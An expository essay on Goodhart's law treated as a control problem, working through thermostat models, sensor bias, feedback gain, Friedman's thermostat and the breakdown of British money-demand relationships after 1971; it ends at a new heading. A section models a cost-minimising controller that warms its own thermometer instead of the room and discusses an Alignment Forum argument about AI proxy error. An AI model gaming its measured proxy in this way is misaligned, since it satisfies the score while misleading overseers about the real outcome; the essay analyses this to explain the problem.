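# Goodhart's law as a control problem: when a measured output stops tracking the intended state

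## What does a control system hold at its reference value?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to school examinations, hospital targets, university rankings and the scores that developers use to train AI systems. In each case, somebody cares about one thing but measures and acts on a proxy, which is another quantity that usually goes along with it.

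In control theory, a feedback system measures a quantity, compares the reading with a desired value and acts to close the gap. If the reading is only a proxy for the state people care about, the system can close the gap completely while that state is not what they intended.

### Once round the loop

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) defines a control system as a device that keeps some measurable property of its surroundings at or near a set value, whatever else is acting on that property. A control system draws on a source of energy to work actively against disturbances, so Kennaway does not count a nail as one, even though a nail also stops things from moving. His examples are a room thermostat, a car's cruise control, and the physiology that keeps a mammal's deep body temperature nearly constant.

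In a thermostat system, the room and its heater are the controlled system, which engineers call the plant, and a thermometer on the wall is the sensor. Somebody sets a dial to the temperature they want, and that setting is the reference value, *r*, also known as the setpoint. The controller subtracts the thermometer's reading, *y*, from *r* and acts only on the result, *r* − *y*, which is called the tracking error. If the reading is below the setpoint, the controller turns the heater up. The room warms, the reading rises, the error shrinks, and the new reading goes back to the controller.

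Frost, an open window or a crowd of guests can also change the room's temperature. Engineers call these disturbances, and for a room it is convenient to combine them into one quantity, *d*, the temperature the room would have without heating. The controller does not need to measure *d* or model its causes. When someone opens a window, the reading drops and the controller turns up the heat. A heater on a timer, which uses no reading, would keep giving the same heat. Feedback is attractive largely because it works against disturbances that the designer never thought of.

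The loop need not be hardware. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, examine a proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly to regulate society through feedback, as ride-hailing apps do with drivers. Passengers rate their drivers, and drivers with poor ratings lose work. The ratings act as the thermometer, and rewards and penalties act as the heater. A passenger's rating is clearly different from the quality of the driving, and a thermostat's reading is different from the room's temperature in the same way, though less obviously.

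### The room and the reading

A wall thermometer measures its own temperature, which is usually close to the room's but may not be if the thermometer is above a radiator or next to a draughty door. The description therefore needs two quantities. The intended variable, *z*, is the quantity the designer wants at a certain value, such as the air temperature where people sit, whether or not anybody measures it. The measured output, *y*, is what the sensor reports. The sensor error is *n* = *y* − *z*.

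Robust control is the part of control theory used to design controllers for plants whose behaviour engineers know only roughly, and its standard diagram has this separation. In the version in Schuster's *Introduction to Multivariable Control* (2020), the plant has two distinct outputs, one that the designer uses to judge performance and one that goes to the controller. In Schuster's worked example, the performance output is the true error, which is the plant's output plus the disturbance, minus the reference value. The controller receives the reference value minus the sum of the plant's output, the disturbance and the sensor noise. A designer can write the true error into the equations and compute it in a simulation, but the finished controller never receives it.

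(Letters vary between textbooks. Schuster's *z* is the true error, not the true temperature, and in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare *y* is the plant's output before any noise joins it. From here on *z* is the true quantity and *y* is the reading, error included.)

Suppose that the number on the dial is also the right temperature for the people in the room. Then a line of algebra connects the two kinds of error:

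*r* − *z* = (*r* − *y*) + *n*

The left side is the target error, the difference between the room's temperature and the temperature people want. The right side contains the tracking error and the sensor error. Feedback reduces the tracking error, but it reduces the target error only as far as *y* follows *z*. If the thermometer reads too high, the room stays too cold even though the display matches the dial.

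Measuring can itself produce such an error. Mari and Ruffini (2018), in *An analysis of Goodhart's law toward a shared conceptual framework of measurement*, give the example of the loading effect, where a voltmeter with too little internal resistance lowers the voltage it measures. A heater controlled by a reading with this kind of bias would hold the room systematically above or below the setpoint. An engineer with a good model of the instrument can calibrate the bias away. Mari and Ruffini are much less hopeful about measurements of people, who may change their behaviour in ways that are hard to quantify in advance because they know they are being assessed.

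The number on the dial is also an incomplete description of what people want. They want a comfortable room, and comfort depends on damp, draughts and clothing as well as temperature. The reference state is the whole condition the designer intends, and *r* is a numerical stand-in for it. Even with a perfect thermometer, *y* and *z* could both equal *r* in an uncomfortably stuffy room.

The intended state, *z*, comes from the people in the room and not from the thermostat, so one could object that it is foreign to the machine. Cristianini and Scantamburlo quote a slogan from the cybernetics writer Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does", and conclude that it is pointless to separate intended from unintended consequences for a control system. By that standard, a thermostat with its sensor above the radiator has the purpose of keeping the air there at *r*. This correctly describes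 what the loop holds constant, but it gives people who are cold elsewhere in the room no way to describe their complaint, which is about *z*.

### Integral action

The simplest kind of controller, a proportional controller, responds in proportion to the present error, so a larger shortfall brings more heat. The strength of its response is the loop gain, *K*. This controller leaves the reading a little short of the reference value. On a cold day the room needs a steady supply of heat, and the controller supplies heat only while there is an error, so some error has to remain.

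Integral action removes the remaining error. The controller adds up the tracking error over time and sets the heater's output according to the running total. The total, and with it the heat, rises while the reading is too low and falls if the reading overshoots. The total holds steady only when the error is zero, at a level that keeps the heater producing as much heat as the weather requires.

Kennaway's simplest example puts this into two equations. Write *u* for the controller's action, here the number of degrees that the heating adds to the room, and assume for the moment a perfect sensor:

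d*u*/d*t* = *k*(*r* − *y*)

*y* = *u* + *d*

In the first equation, the action changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error, with *k* setting the speed. The second adds the action to the disturbance to give the temperature. If *r* and *d* are constant, the action keeps changing until the error is zero and *y* = *r*. At that point *u* = *r* − *d*, the warmth needed beyond what the weather provides. Kennaway contrasts this with a ball in a bowl, which rests off centre under a steady push, whereas the integrating controller brings the temperature all the way back to *r* under a steady disturbance.

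It does so in a time of roughly 1/*k*. When Kennaway let the disturbance wander at random, the error no longer vanished, but its typical size was about 23 times smaller than that of the disturbance. If the action takes effect only after a delay of length λ, as with a slow radiator, this controller is stable only if *k* stays below about 1/λ. A real heater also has a maximum output, which it cannot exceed however much error accumulates.

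Integral action is common in industry. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used the PID algorithm. This algorithm combines the present error (the proportional term), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative).

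If we put the sensor error back, so that *y* = *u* + *d* + *n*, and *n* is also constant, the action still settles when *y* = *r*, but the true temperature is then *z* = *r* − *n*. Integral action has removed the tracking error, but the room temperature is off by the full sensor error. Both *d* and *n* are added to the reading, so the controller compensates for both. That is the right response to a cold draught, but with a faulty thermometer it means heating or cooling the room to cancel an error that exists only in the reading.

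### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

In *Problems of monetary management*, a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart (1975) remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was referring to regularities linking the money supply to incomes and prices, which central banks were trying to use to guide policy.

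Goodhart calls the remark "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview that appears in Radix UK's *Big data*. A first-person account titled *Goodhart's law* (2018), which a central-banking blog reposted, describes it as semi-jocular and based on limited empirical observation, without deeper analysis. He did not mean it as a theorem, which is a reason not to treat the law as settling any particular case. Whether a given proxy will fail under control depends on what links it to the intended variable.

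The best-known wording came two decades later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), changed this to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The machine-learning researchers Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi quote her version as the law itself in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. Goodhart kept his own wording, and the abstract of his 2006 article on inflation in the euro area repeats his sentence from 1975.

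The two versions make different claims. In the 1975 version, a relationship between quantities breaks down when somebody relies on it to control one of them. Strathern's version has only one quantity, the measure, which stops being good when it becomes a target. A thermostat refutes this as a general claim. It both measures and targets temperature, which remains a good measure, as Mari and Ruffini point out after comparing the two wordings. Davies, in the blog essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, adds the case of smallpox. A campaign to eradicate the disease targets the number of infections, which remains a very good measure of the campaign's progress.

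Davies thinks that the original wording escapes these counterexamples because it covers only policy that relies on proxies for a complex system's internal state, which nobody can observe directly. He advises targeting the thing one cares about rather than something one believes is related to it. This is sound where it is possible, but a controller only ever has a reading, and even temperature has to be measured with a thermometer. An ordinary thermostat avoids the problem because its thermometer is physically linked to the surrounding air, and heating the room does not weaken that link. If the thermometer is above a radiator, the link is weaker because the heater warms the sensor more than it warms the room, so the controller's own action changes the relationship between *y* and *z*.

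Mari and Ruffini try to rescue the later wording by proposing that a target spoils a measure when whoever is being measured knows about it, can change in response and has an interest in doing so. This condition fits employees and universities well, but it is too narrow as a general account of how proxies go wrong. A thermostat mounted above a radiator can leave the room cold, even though the air it measures has no interests.

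### Regulating and maximising

The thermostat regulates by holding *y* at *r*. It corrects a reading that is too high just as it corrects one that is too low, and it stops correcting when the reading equals the reference value. A system that maximises tries to make a score as high as possible, so it keeps searching as long as some available change would raise the score. Cristianini and Scantamburlo count both as goal-driven systems, listing a thermostat that pursues homeostasis (a steady internal condition) beside an economic agent that maximises profit.

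Regulation can be rewritten mathematically as maximising the score −(*r* − *y*)², which is highest exactly when *y* = *r*. In practice, regulation and maximisation differ in whether the score has a reachable maximum at a point the designer chose in advance. Many real arrangements combine them. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite the terms of Handy, an app for household services, under which the company may deactivate a worker whose average rating drops below a minimum. This resembles a one-sided setpoint. On eBay, by contrast, a top-rated seller can get about 3% more for the same item, which gives sellers a reason to keep improving their ratings.

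A regulator and a maximiser can both fail through a proxy. A regulator with a faulty sensor brings the measured output, *y*, to the reference value, *r*, but leaves the intended state, *z*, elsewhere. For a maximiser, the corresponding quantities are the intended value, *V*, which is the true worth of an outcome, and the proxy score, *M*, which the maximiser receives for that outcome. *M* can keep rising after *V* has stopped. For example, university rankings began as published indicators of performance, meant to make institutions more accountable to the public. According to the sociological research that Cristianini and Scantamburlo draw on, universities responded by hiring "ranking managers" and manipulating their internal rules to raise their scores. As with a regulator, relying on a proxy does not always lead to failure. Majka and colleagues describe a line of formal work that tries to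 separate the cases in which optimising a proxy serves the unknown intended goal from those in which it does harm.

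## What does stronger feedback do when the measurement is wrong?

An integrating controller brings the temperature reading exactly to the setpoint, so a constant sensor error shifts the room's actual temperature by the full amount of the error. A controller with lower loop gain passes on less of that error, but it also lets the weather affect the room's temperature more.

The proportional controller is the easiest case, because its heat is simply *K* times the tracking error. Once everything has settled, three equations describe the room:

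*z* = *d* + *u*

*y* = *z* + *n*

*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*)

Solving for *z* gives

*z* = (*d* + *K*(*r* − *n*)) / (1 + *K*)

which is easier to understand as a sum of two parts:

*z* = *S* · *d* + *T* · (*r* − *n*), with *S* = 1/(1 + *K*) and *T* = *K*/(1 + *K*)

Control engineers call *S* the sensitivity and *T* the complementary sensitivity. They always add up to one, so the room's temperature is a weighted average of *d*, the temperature without heating, and *r* − *n*, the temperature at which the faulty thermometer shows the setpoint. Raising the gain moves weight from *d* to *r* − *n*.

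Subtracting *z* from *r* gives the target error:

*r* − *z* = *S*(*r* − *d*) + *T* · *n*

The textbook *Control Theory Tutorial* gives nearly the same expression for signals that change over time, except that its disturbance passes through the plant first. A designer wants both weights to be small, but any gain that shrinks *S* brings *T* closer to one. The designer also can't remove the sensor error's influence while keeping the dial's, because the controller receives only *r* − *z* − *n*. A thermometer that reads two degrees low therefore affects the room exactly as an accurate one would with the dial set two degrees higher.

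### A thermometer that reads two degrees low

Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees, the room would be at 5 without heating, and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, so *r* = 20, *d* = 5 and *n* = −2.

| Gain *K* | Room *z* | Reading *y* | Tracking error *r* − *y* | Target error *r* − *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no heating) | 5 | 3 | 17 | 15 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 19.17 | 17.17 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
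| 7.5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 20.45 | 18.45 | 1.55 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 21.83 | 19.83 | 0.17 | −1.83 |
| Limit of high gain | 22 | 20 | 0 | −2 |

The tracking error shrinks all the way down the table. The target error shrinks to zero at *K* = 7.5, then grows in the other direction. A proportional controller stops short of its setpoint, and at *K* = 7.5 this shortfall cancels the error from the thermometer, which reads 2 degrees low. Anyone who looks only at the display sees 18, two degrees short, and has a good reason to raise the gain. Raising it improves the display but overheats the room, by at most 2 degrees, the size of the sensor error.

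The cancellation at a gain of 7.5 depends on the weather, so that gain is not a remedy. The room settles at 18.82 if *d* falls to −5 and at 21.18 if *d* rises to 15. At *K* = 100, the temperatures in the same two cases are 21.73 and 21.93. Strong feedback makes the error nearly the same in all weather, so the occupants can correct it by turning the dial down to 18.

The turning point also depends on the direction of the sensor error. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the target error falls steadily from 15 towards 2 as the gain rises, so more gain always helps. In either case, the target error is a weighted average of *r* − *d* and *n*, so it lies between them. Strong feedback leaves the room further from the target than no heating would only when the sensor error is larger than the unheated room's error. On a mild day with *d* = 19, for instance, the unheated room is 1 degree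 too cold, and a high-gain controller whose thermometer reads 2 degrees too low makes it 2 degrees too warm.

### Fast noise, slow bias and delay

The formula above describes a room at rest, but the weather changes and a reading may jitter from one moment to the next. Engineers therefore treat each signal as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations and work out *S* and *T* separately for every frequency. Disturbances and setpoint changes are mostly slow, while measurement noise is mostly fast. The usual design, set out in Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, therefore has a large loop gain at low frequencies and a small one at high frequencies. This makes *S* small where the disturbances are and *T* small where the noise is, though the two weights still add up to one at each frequency.

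Suppose the thermometer is right on average, but each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. After each reading, the controller adds a fraction *g* of the tracking error to the heating, and the room responds fully before the next reading. In steady weather, the room's temperature then averages exactly 20 degrees, and its variance is *g*/(2 − *g*) times that of the noise.

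With *g* = 0.1, the room's temperature has a standard deviation of only 0.46 degrees, but the controller needs 22 readings to remove nine tenths of a sudden change in the weather. With *g* = 1, it removes the change after a single reading but passes on the full 2 degrees of noise. At *g* = 1.9, every correction overshoots and the standard deviation is 8.7 degrees, more than four times the thermometer's. At *g* = 2, the room never settles. The limit on the damage from a constant sensor error therefore does not apply to a fluctuating error, which a loop close to instability can amplify well beyond its original size.

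Measurement noise also strains the heater. In an example from Åström and Murray, a sudden measurement error of one unit drives the control signal to a peak of 13. Such swings wear out valves and motors and can push them to the end of their range. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists only two bad properties of feedback: it may cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system.

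Delay limits the gain even with a perfect thermometer. If a radiator takes ten minutes to have any effect, no controller can correct a draught sooner than that. The course notes *Limitations for SISO systems* start from the best possible result with a delay θ, which is perfect tracking θ late. The sensitivity of this ideal loop reaches a magnitude of one at about 1/θ radians per unit of time, where feedback no longer reduces disturbances. For the radiator, that is a disturbance with a cycle of about an hour. The loop doubles a disturbance with a twenty-minute cycle, because the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to it.

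In that last case *S* is 2 and *T* is −1. They still add up to one, but their sizes do not, as Lanari warns in *Performance*. At most frequencies both are complex numbers, which represent a shift in timing as well as a change in size.

A better controller cannot make the sensitivity *S* small at every frequency either. Dahleh and colleagues describe this limit as the waterbed effect. For a broad class of loops, the logarithm of the size of *S*, summed over all frequencies, is fixed, and the sum is zero if the plant and controller are each stable on their own. Reducing *S* in one frequency range therefore raises it in another. Åström and Murray call the choice of crossover frequency, where the loop gain falls to one, a compromise among reducing disturbances, limiting noise and staying robust.

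All of this depends on the noise varying faster than the disturbances. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees low has a constant error, and the designer has deliberately made *T* close to one at the lowest frequencies so that the room follows the dial. Filtering the reading smooths out the jitter but leaves the 2-degree error.

### When the heater warms the thermometer

In the examples so far, the sensor error did not depend on what the controller did. For a thermometer above the radiator it does. Suppose that each degree of warmth which the heater adds to the room adds a further 0.2 degrees to the thermometer:

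*y* = *z* + 0.2*u*

With integral action and the dial at 20, the controller adjusts the heat until *y* = 20. Since *z* = *d* + *u*, this means *d* + 1.2*u* = 20. If *d* = 5, the heating adds 12.5 degrees and the room settles at 17.5. In colder weather, with *d* = −5, the heating adds 20.83 degrees and the room settles at only 15.83, though the display still shows 20.

In general, *r* − *z* = (*r* − *d*)/6, so the room falls short by a sixth of the warming it needed. This is still much better than no heating, but the error is now largest when people most need the heating, and a constant correction cannot remove it. If the occupants turn the dial up to 23 on the first cold day, the room reaches 20 as they wanted. When *d* then falls to −5, the room drops to 18.33, and when *d* rises to 15, it warms to 21.67. To stay at 20, they would have to keep adjusting the dial by hand.

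The problem is worse if the heater cools its own thermometer. If it draws cold outside air past the sensor so that *y* = *z* − 0.5*u*, each degree of heating raises the reading by only half a degree. With *d* = 5, the controller must warm the room by 30 degrees to bring the reading to 20. The room ends up at 35, which is 15 degrees too hot and as far from the target as it would have been without heating. With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the equations put the room at 80 degrees, although a real heater would reach its maximum output long before then. The less the reading responds to the heater, the harder the controller drives it, and the error has no upper limit in the equations. In each version, the error arises even though the sensor measures the temperature of the air around it accurately and without noise.

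### Warming the thermometer alone

In a room with one heater, the position of the sensor fixes how much of the heater's effect reaches the thermometer alone. Now give the controller a second device, a tiny heating element attached to the thermometer, which warms the sensor by *v* degrees and has no effect on the room:

*z* = *d* + *u*

*y* = *d* + *u* + *v*

To bring the reading to 20 when *d* = 5, the controller needs *u* + *v* = 15, and any split between them works. An ordinary thermostat has no rule for choosing the split, but a controller designed to reach the setpoint at the lowest cost chooses it based on the prices.

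Suppose each degree of *u* takes *a* units of energy and each degree of *v* takes *b* units, and neither *u* nor *v* can be negative. If *b* is less than *a*, the solution that uses the least energy is *v* = 15 and *u* = 0. The room stays at 5 degrees, the display shows 20, and the tracking error is zero. Warming a thermometer takes far less energy than warming a room, so a controller that minimises energy would heat only the thermometer. If *b* were greater than *a*, it would heat only the room, which would reach 20 degrees.

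The all-or-nothing switch comes from the assumption of constant prices. Engineers often use costs that grow with the square of the effort, such as *au*² + *bv*², and the cheapest split is then

*u* = 15*b*/(*a* + *b*)

If the coefficient for warming the room is a hundred times that for warming the thermometer, the room reaches 5.15 degrees. With equal coefficients, it reaches 12.5. Even when the thermometer's coefficient is nine times the room's, the room stops at 18.5, because the first small amount of *v* adds almost no penalty. With this kind of penalty, raising the thermometer's coefficient reduces use of the shortcut but never quite eliminates it, so removing the heating element is more reliable.

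The failure requires a way to change the thermometer's reading without changing the room's temperature, and a controller that can do this with less effort than heating or cooling the room. Higher gain is not the cause. A better thermometer would not help, because this one already measures its own temperature correctly.

### Does the error always win?

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Gordon Seidoh Worley argues that the problem Goodhart described is "just a fact of any control system". This is one reason he is pessimistic about building AI systems that reliably do what people want. He imagines a governor that regulates a quantity using a measurement of it. Every real measurement has some error, and because the governor acts on the measurement, the error affects the quantity. He concludes that if the governor runs for long enough, the error comes to dominate the quantity.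 Worley calls the argument "a bit handwavy" and asks whether the claim is worth trying to prove.

A commenter replied that noisy observations should not be a big problem for control systems in general. In the commenter's example, a government wants fewer mosquitoes but has only rough estimates of their numbers in each county. It will spend too much in some counties and too little in others, but its response will be roughly right and the mosquitoes will decline. The commenter did accept that, under extreme pressure, the people running the programme might bribe the surveyors to report low counts. Worley answered that by "error" he meant every source of error, including bribery.

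For a fixed bias, the formula supports Worley in one respect. As the gain rises, *S* goes to zero and *T* to one, so any remaining target error comes entirely from the sensor. But this error need not dominate the temperature. In the high-gain limit the room is at 22 degrees, with 20 from the dial and 2 from the faulty thermometer.

Running the loop for longer does not increase the error, even with an integrating controller, because the controller stops increasing the heat when the reading reaches 20. If the bias stays at 2 degrees, the room is 2 degrees too warm after a day and after ten years. A drifting thermometer would make the room temperature drift with it.

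With random noise, the commenter is right as long as the gain is moderate. The room stays at the correct temperature on average, and a slow controller smooths out most of the jitter. At *g* = 1.9, however, the noise in the room was more than four times the noise in the thermometer, because the loop is close to instability. A designer can avoid this by reducing the gain, which Worley suggests as a remedy along with better measurement. The mosquito programme also has no setpoint at which to stop, and pushing a measured quantity as far as it will go can lead to losses without limit.

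Worley's conclusion is strongest when the controller's own actions cause the error. With the heating element on the thermometer, the sensor reads 15 degrees too high, which is the full rise the controller was meant to produce, and the room is no warmer than if the heating were off. Bribing surveyors similarly lowers the reported count without affecting the mosquitoes. But this outcome doesn't follow from Worley's premise that every measurement contains some error. A random error of a tenth of a degree doesn't let the controller warm the sensor without warming the room, whereas attaching a heating element does, even if the thermometer is perfectly accurate.

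Another participant asked Worley where the error would be in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Worley replied that it would be whatever the designers forgot to include, such as a wish to win without harmful side effects. In the room example, the omissions are the damp and stuffiness that a temperature reading leaves out. Counting omissions as error makes it much more plausible that every control system has some error. It also makes the claim about domination harder to assess, because an omission has no fixed size like the 2 degrees of a faulty thermometer. How large it can grow depends on what the controller can change and which of those changes the measurement misses.

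## Why do statistical relationships break down when they are used for control?

In the room, the link between heater and thermometer is physical, and anyone can inspect it. Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about a pattern in past records. That pattern can collapse in two ways. Successful control can remove a correlation from the records while the causal link behind it still works, which we can call masking. An intervention can also change the link itself, because people or firms behave differently afterwards. Economists call this structural change.

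### A house with a good thermostat

Suppose a house has a perfect thermostat, and a visitor records the boiler's fuel use, the outdoor temperature and the indoor temperature every day for a winter. The boiler burns more fuel on colder days, but the indoor temperature is always 20 degrees, so it does not vary with either fuel use or the weather. A visitor who had never seen a boiler might conclude that burning fuel does not warm the house and that cold weather does not cool it.

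Economists call this Milton Friedman's thermostat. Friedman, the best-known advocate of controlling inflation through the money supply, compared the US Federal Reserve to a thermostat in a 2003 newspaper article. The Canadian economist Nick Rowe later drew the inference about missing correlations in a blog post. The point is much older, and economists first used it against Friedman. *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (Peston, 1972) credits it to Kareken and Solow, who had objected to Friedman in 1963 that a perfectly successful monetary policy would show no correlation between changes in money and the level of economic activity.

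Peston worked the point out for a government that tries to steady the economy. Let *z* be national output and *u* government spending, both as deviations from their averages. Without one term for the delayed effect of shocks, the model is

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *a* · *z*ₜ + *u*ₜ + *e*ₜ₊₁

Here *a* is the share of a boom or slump that carries over to the next period, and *e* is a random shock that nobody can foresee. The government sees current output and responds in proportion, *u*ₜ = *h* · *z*ₜ. The best choice is *h* = −*a*, which cancels everything that carries over and leaves only the new shock. With *a* = 0.8 and a shock variance of one, the model gives these results:

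| Response *h* | Variance of output | Correlation of spending with next period's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 0.9 |
| 0 (no policy) | 2.78 | undefined, as spending never varies |
| −0.3 | 1.33 | −0.5 |
| −0.8 (best) | 1 | 0 |
| −1.3 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| −1.7 | 5.26 | 0.9 |

In every row, an extra unit of spending raises the next period's output by exactly one unit. But a statistician who had only the records would find a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect, depending on how the government behaved, and would find zero correlation under the best policy.

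Peston concluded that the sign of the correlation doesn't help in judging a policy. This goes slightly too far, because his formula for the correlation omits the sign of *h*. With that sign included, the correlation in his model is negative only when policy makes output steadier. It can be positive whether policy makes output more or less steady, as the rows for −1.3 and −1.7 show.

### Why the correlation disappears

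Kennaway found the same pattern in his simulation of the integrating controller. He held the reference value at zero and let the disturbance vary randomly on a timescale of about a second, while the controller responded in about a hundredth of a second. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between the action and the controlled variable was 0.002. The correlation between the action and the disturbance was −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other. The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable was 0.043, which Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero.

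The near-zero correlation between action and result is not a lucky cancellation. With the reference value at zero, the controller changes its action at the rate d*u*/d*t* = −*ky*, so the reading is proportional to the speed at which the action is changing. Over a run of length *T*, this gives

average of *u* · *y* = −(*u*(*T*)² − *u*(0)²) / (2*kT*)

The action stays within limits, so the right side shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. In the house, the boiler's output rises when the room is slightly too cold and falls when the room is slightly too warm. It passes through any given level about as often while rising as while falling, so the two cases balance.

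The other two correlations follow from the quality of the control. The disturbance is *d* = *y* − *u*, and since *y* and *u* are uncorrelated, its variance is the sum of theirs. The standard deviation of the disturbance is 23.2 times that of the controlled variable, so the correlation between them must be 1/23.2, or 0.043, and the correlation between action and disturbance must be −√(1 − 1/23.2²), or −0.999. A better controller would bring the first correlation closer to zero and the second closer to −1.

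Collecting more data does not help, and neither does measuring most of the disturbance. Kennaway split the disturbance into a part that an observer could record, which had nine tenths of the variance, and a part that the observer could not. The controlled variable is exactly the sum of the action and the whole disturbance. But its correlation with the sum of the action and the recorded part was only 0.132, because the unrecorded part still varied about seven times as much as the controlled variable. Many methods of inferring causes from observational data assume faithfulness, which means roughly that there is no causation without correlation. Kennaway argues that control systems violate this assumption by working properly.

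The correlation between action and controlled variable reappears when the reference value changes. In a second simulation, where the reference value also drifted at random, it rose to 0.718. Altig and Nosal (2009), in *Commentary*, describe a similar exception for central banks. When a central bank holds inflation steady, inflation loses its correlation with short-run movements in money, but a change in the long-run growth rate of money still shows up in the long-run rate of inflation. They add that frequent policy errors leave some of the short-run correlation intact.

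### British money after 1971

Masking doesn't explain the British experience from which Goodhart drew his remark. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England were estimating the demand for money, the amount people and firms want to hold given incomes, prices and interest rates. If this relationship were stable, an authority could infer spending from the amount of money and expect to restrain spending by limiting money.

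In *The importance of money* (June 1970), Goodhart and Crockett reviewed the evidence on how interest rates affect the amount of money people hold. Most estimates showed that people hold less money when rates are higher, but the size of the effect varied widely. If rates rose by a tenth, say from 4% to 4.4%, money holdings could fall by between £150 million and £1,500 million. Goodhart and Crockett called this relationship neither particularly strong nor stable. They also pointed out that the set of assets people accept as money had changed and could change again.

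The following year, a reform called Competition and Credit Control ended the authorities' ceilings on bank lending and the cartel through which the large clearing banks had paid depositors two percentage points less than the official Bank Rate. From September 1971 the clearing banks competed for large deposits, and they began to issue certificates of deposit, which were tradable receipts for large sums that paid a market rate of interest.

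In 1974, Hacche tested the old relationship in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. He fitted equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for M1, a narrow measure made up of cash and current accounts, missed by more than twice its standard error in only two quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure that includes interest-earning deposits, underpredicted growth by that much in eight. Over those ten quarters, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%, while companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled.

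The reform explains this contrast well. Deposits that paid a competitive rate had become attractive for savings, and M3 counted them while M1 did not. Hacche also noted that Canada had abolished a similar cartel in 1967, after which its money measures behaved in much the same way. Some British companies found they could borrow from one bank and deposit the money with another at a profit. This raised M3 without raising spending, much as the heating element warmed the thermometer without warming the room, although the companies were interested only in the profit and not in the statistic.

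In simplified form, the growth of M3 is

*m* = *x* + *s*

where *x* is the part that goes with growth in spending and *s* is the part that comes from savers switching into bank deposits. If *s* hardly varies, *m* is a good guide to *x*. After 1971 *s* varied a great deal. A fast-growing money supply then meant a larger store of savings as well as, or instead of, more spending, so money growth became a poor guide to inflation.

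The old data could not have revealed the danger. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that the cartel had fixed the pattern of relative interest rates for decades, so there was no experience of what would happen when it shifted. Even so, he and two colleagues at the Bank had argued in internal papers in 1969 that ending the ceilings and the cartel together would require a power to limit how much banks could bid for deposits. The authorities introduced a partial control, nicknamed the corset, at the end of 1973.

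Hacche tested whether adding the missing interest rate, the rate on certificates of deposit, would restore the relationship, using data up to the end of 1972. The rate had a clear effect, and the equation fitted better. But the estimated increase in M3 for each extra per cent of income also changed, from roughly half a per cent to about one per cent, so he concluded that the missing rate did not account for all the forecasting errors.

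Taylor's *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money* used a longer run of data and reached a more favourable result. Its equation for sterling M3, the part of M3 held in pounds, showed no instability from the 1971 reform and forecast well from 1981 to 1985. The main new variable was the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. This suggests that people's underlying behaviour was steadier than the early failures implied. The result is less useful to a policymaker, who in 1971 could not have included the rate on accounts that did not yet exist. A stable equation for *m* also does not make *m* a good stand-in for *x*, because savers still move *s* when deposit rates change.

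### Did the targets cause the breakdown?

The events of 1971 to 1974 clearly show structural change, but they are an awkward example of Goodhart's own sentence, in which a regularity collapses because pressure is placed on it. A company that moved its cash into certificates of deposit was responding to an interest rate. It did not need to know whether officials had an objective for M3, and often could not have known. According to *The 1981 Budget*, British governments had worked with money objectives since the late 1960s, some of them public and others known only to a handful of politicians and officials.

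Goodhart compared countries to argue that the breakdowns were connected with targets. According to *Goodhart's law*, each central bank chose as its target the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income, and by 1975 the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the chosen measures. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have said of these targets that "rather they left us".

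Selection could explain part of this pattern. If several measures of money have equally loose relationships with income, one of them will look best over any given period by luck, and it will seem to deteriorate when that luck ends. Selection alone would bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others, but not below it. The account gives no figures to show whether the measure fell to that level or below it.

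Masking explains the British case poorly, because it hides correlations by keeping the controlled variable steady, and M3 rose by three quarters in two and a half years. The remaining explanation is that behaviour changed, either among banks and depositors or among the authorities. Goodhart observes that officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate. Poole, drawing on American experience in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that a central bank can always escape a money target it does not want to be bound by, because economists disagree about what to count as money and regulations distort the growth of particular kinds of deposit.

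The economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason for such failures in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. An estimated equation summarises how people behaved under past policy, but their behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. Suppose firms produce 1% more than usual for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds their expectation. While inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, firms expect 2%, and the records show output rising by 1% with each extra point of inflation. If the government then aims for 5% inflation, the equation predicts 3% more output. Firms soon come to expect 5%, and the extra output disappears. They still respond to surprises as before, but output is now at its usual level when inflation is 5% rather than 2%.

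Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this argument and is somewhat broader, since it also covers the authorities' own conduct. The critique does not apply to the room, because air doesn't form expectations about the thermostat. Some relationships can still hold under a new policy. In the example, an equation linking output to *unexpected* inflation would have survived the change.

### One pattern in brains, birds and institutions?

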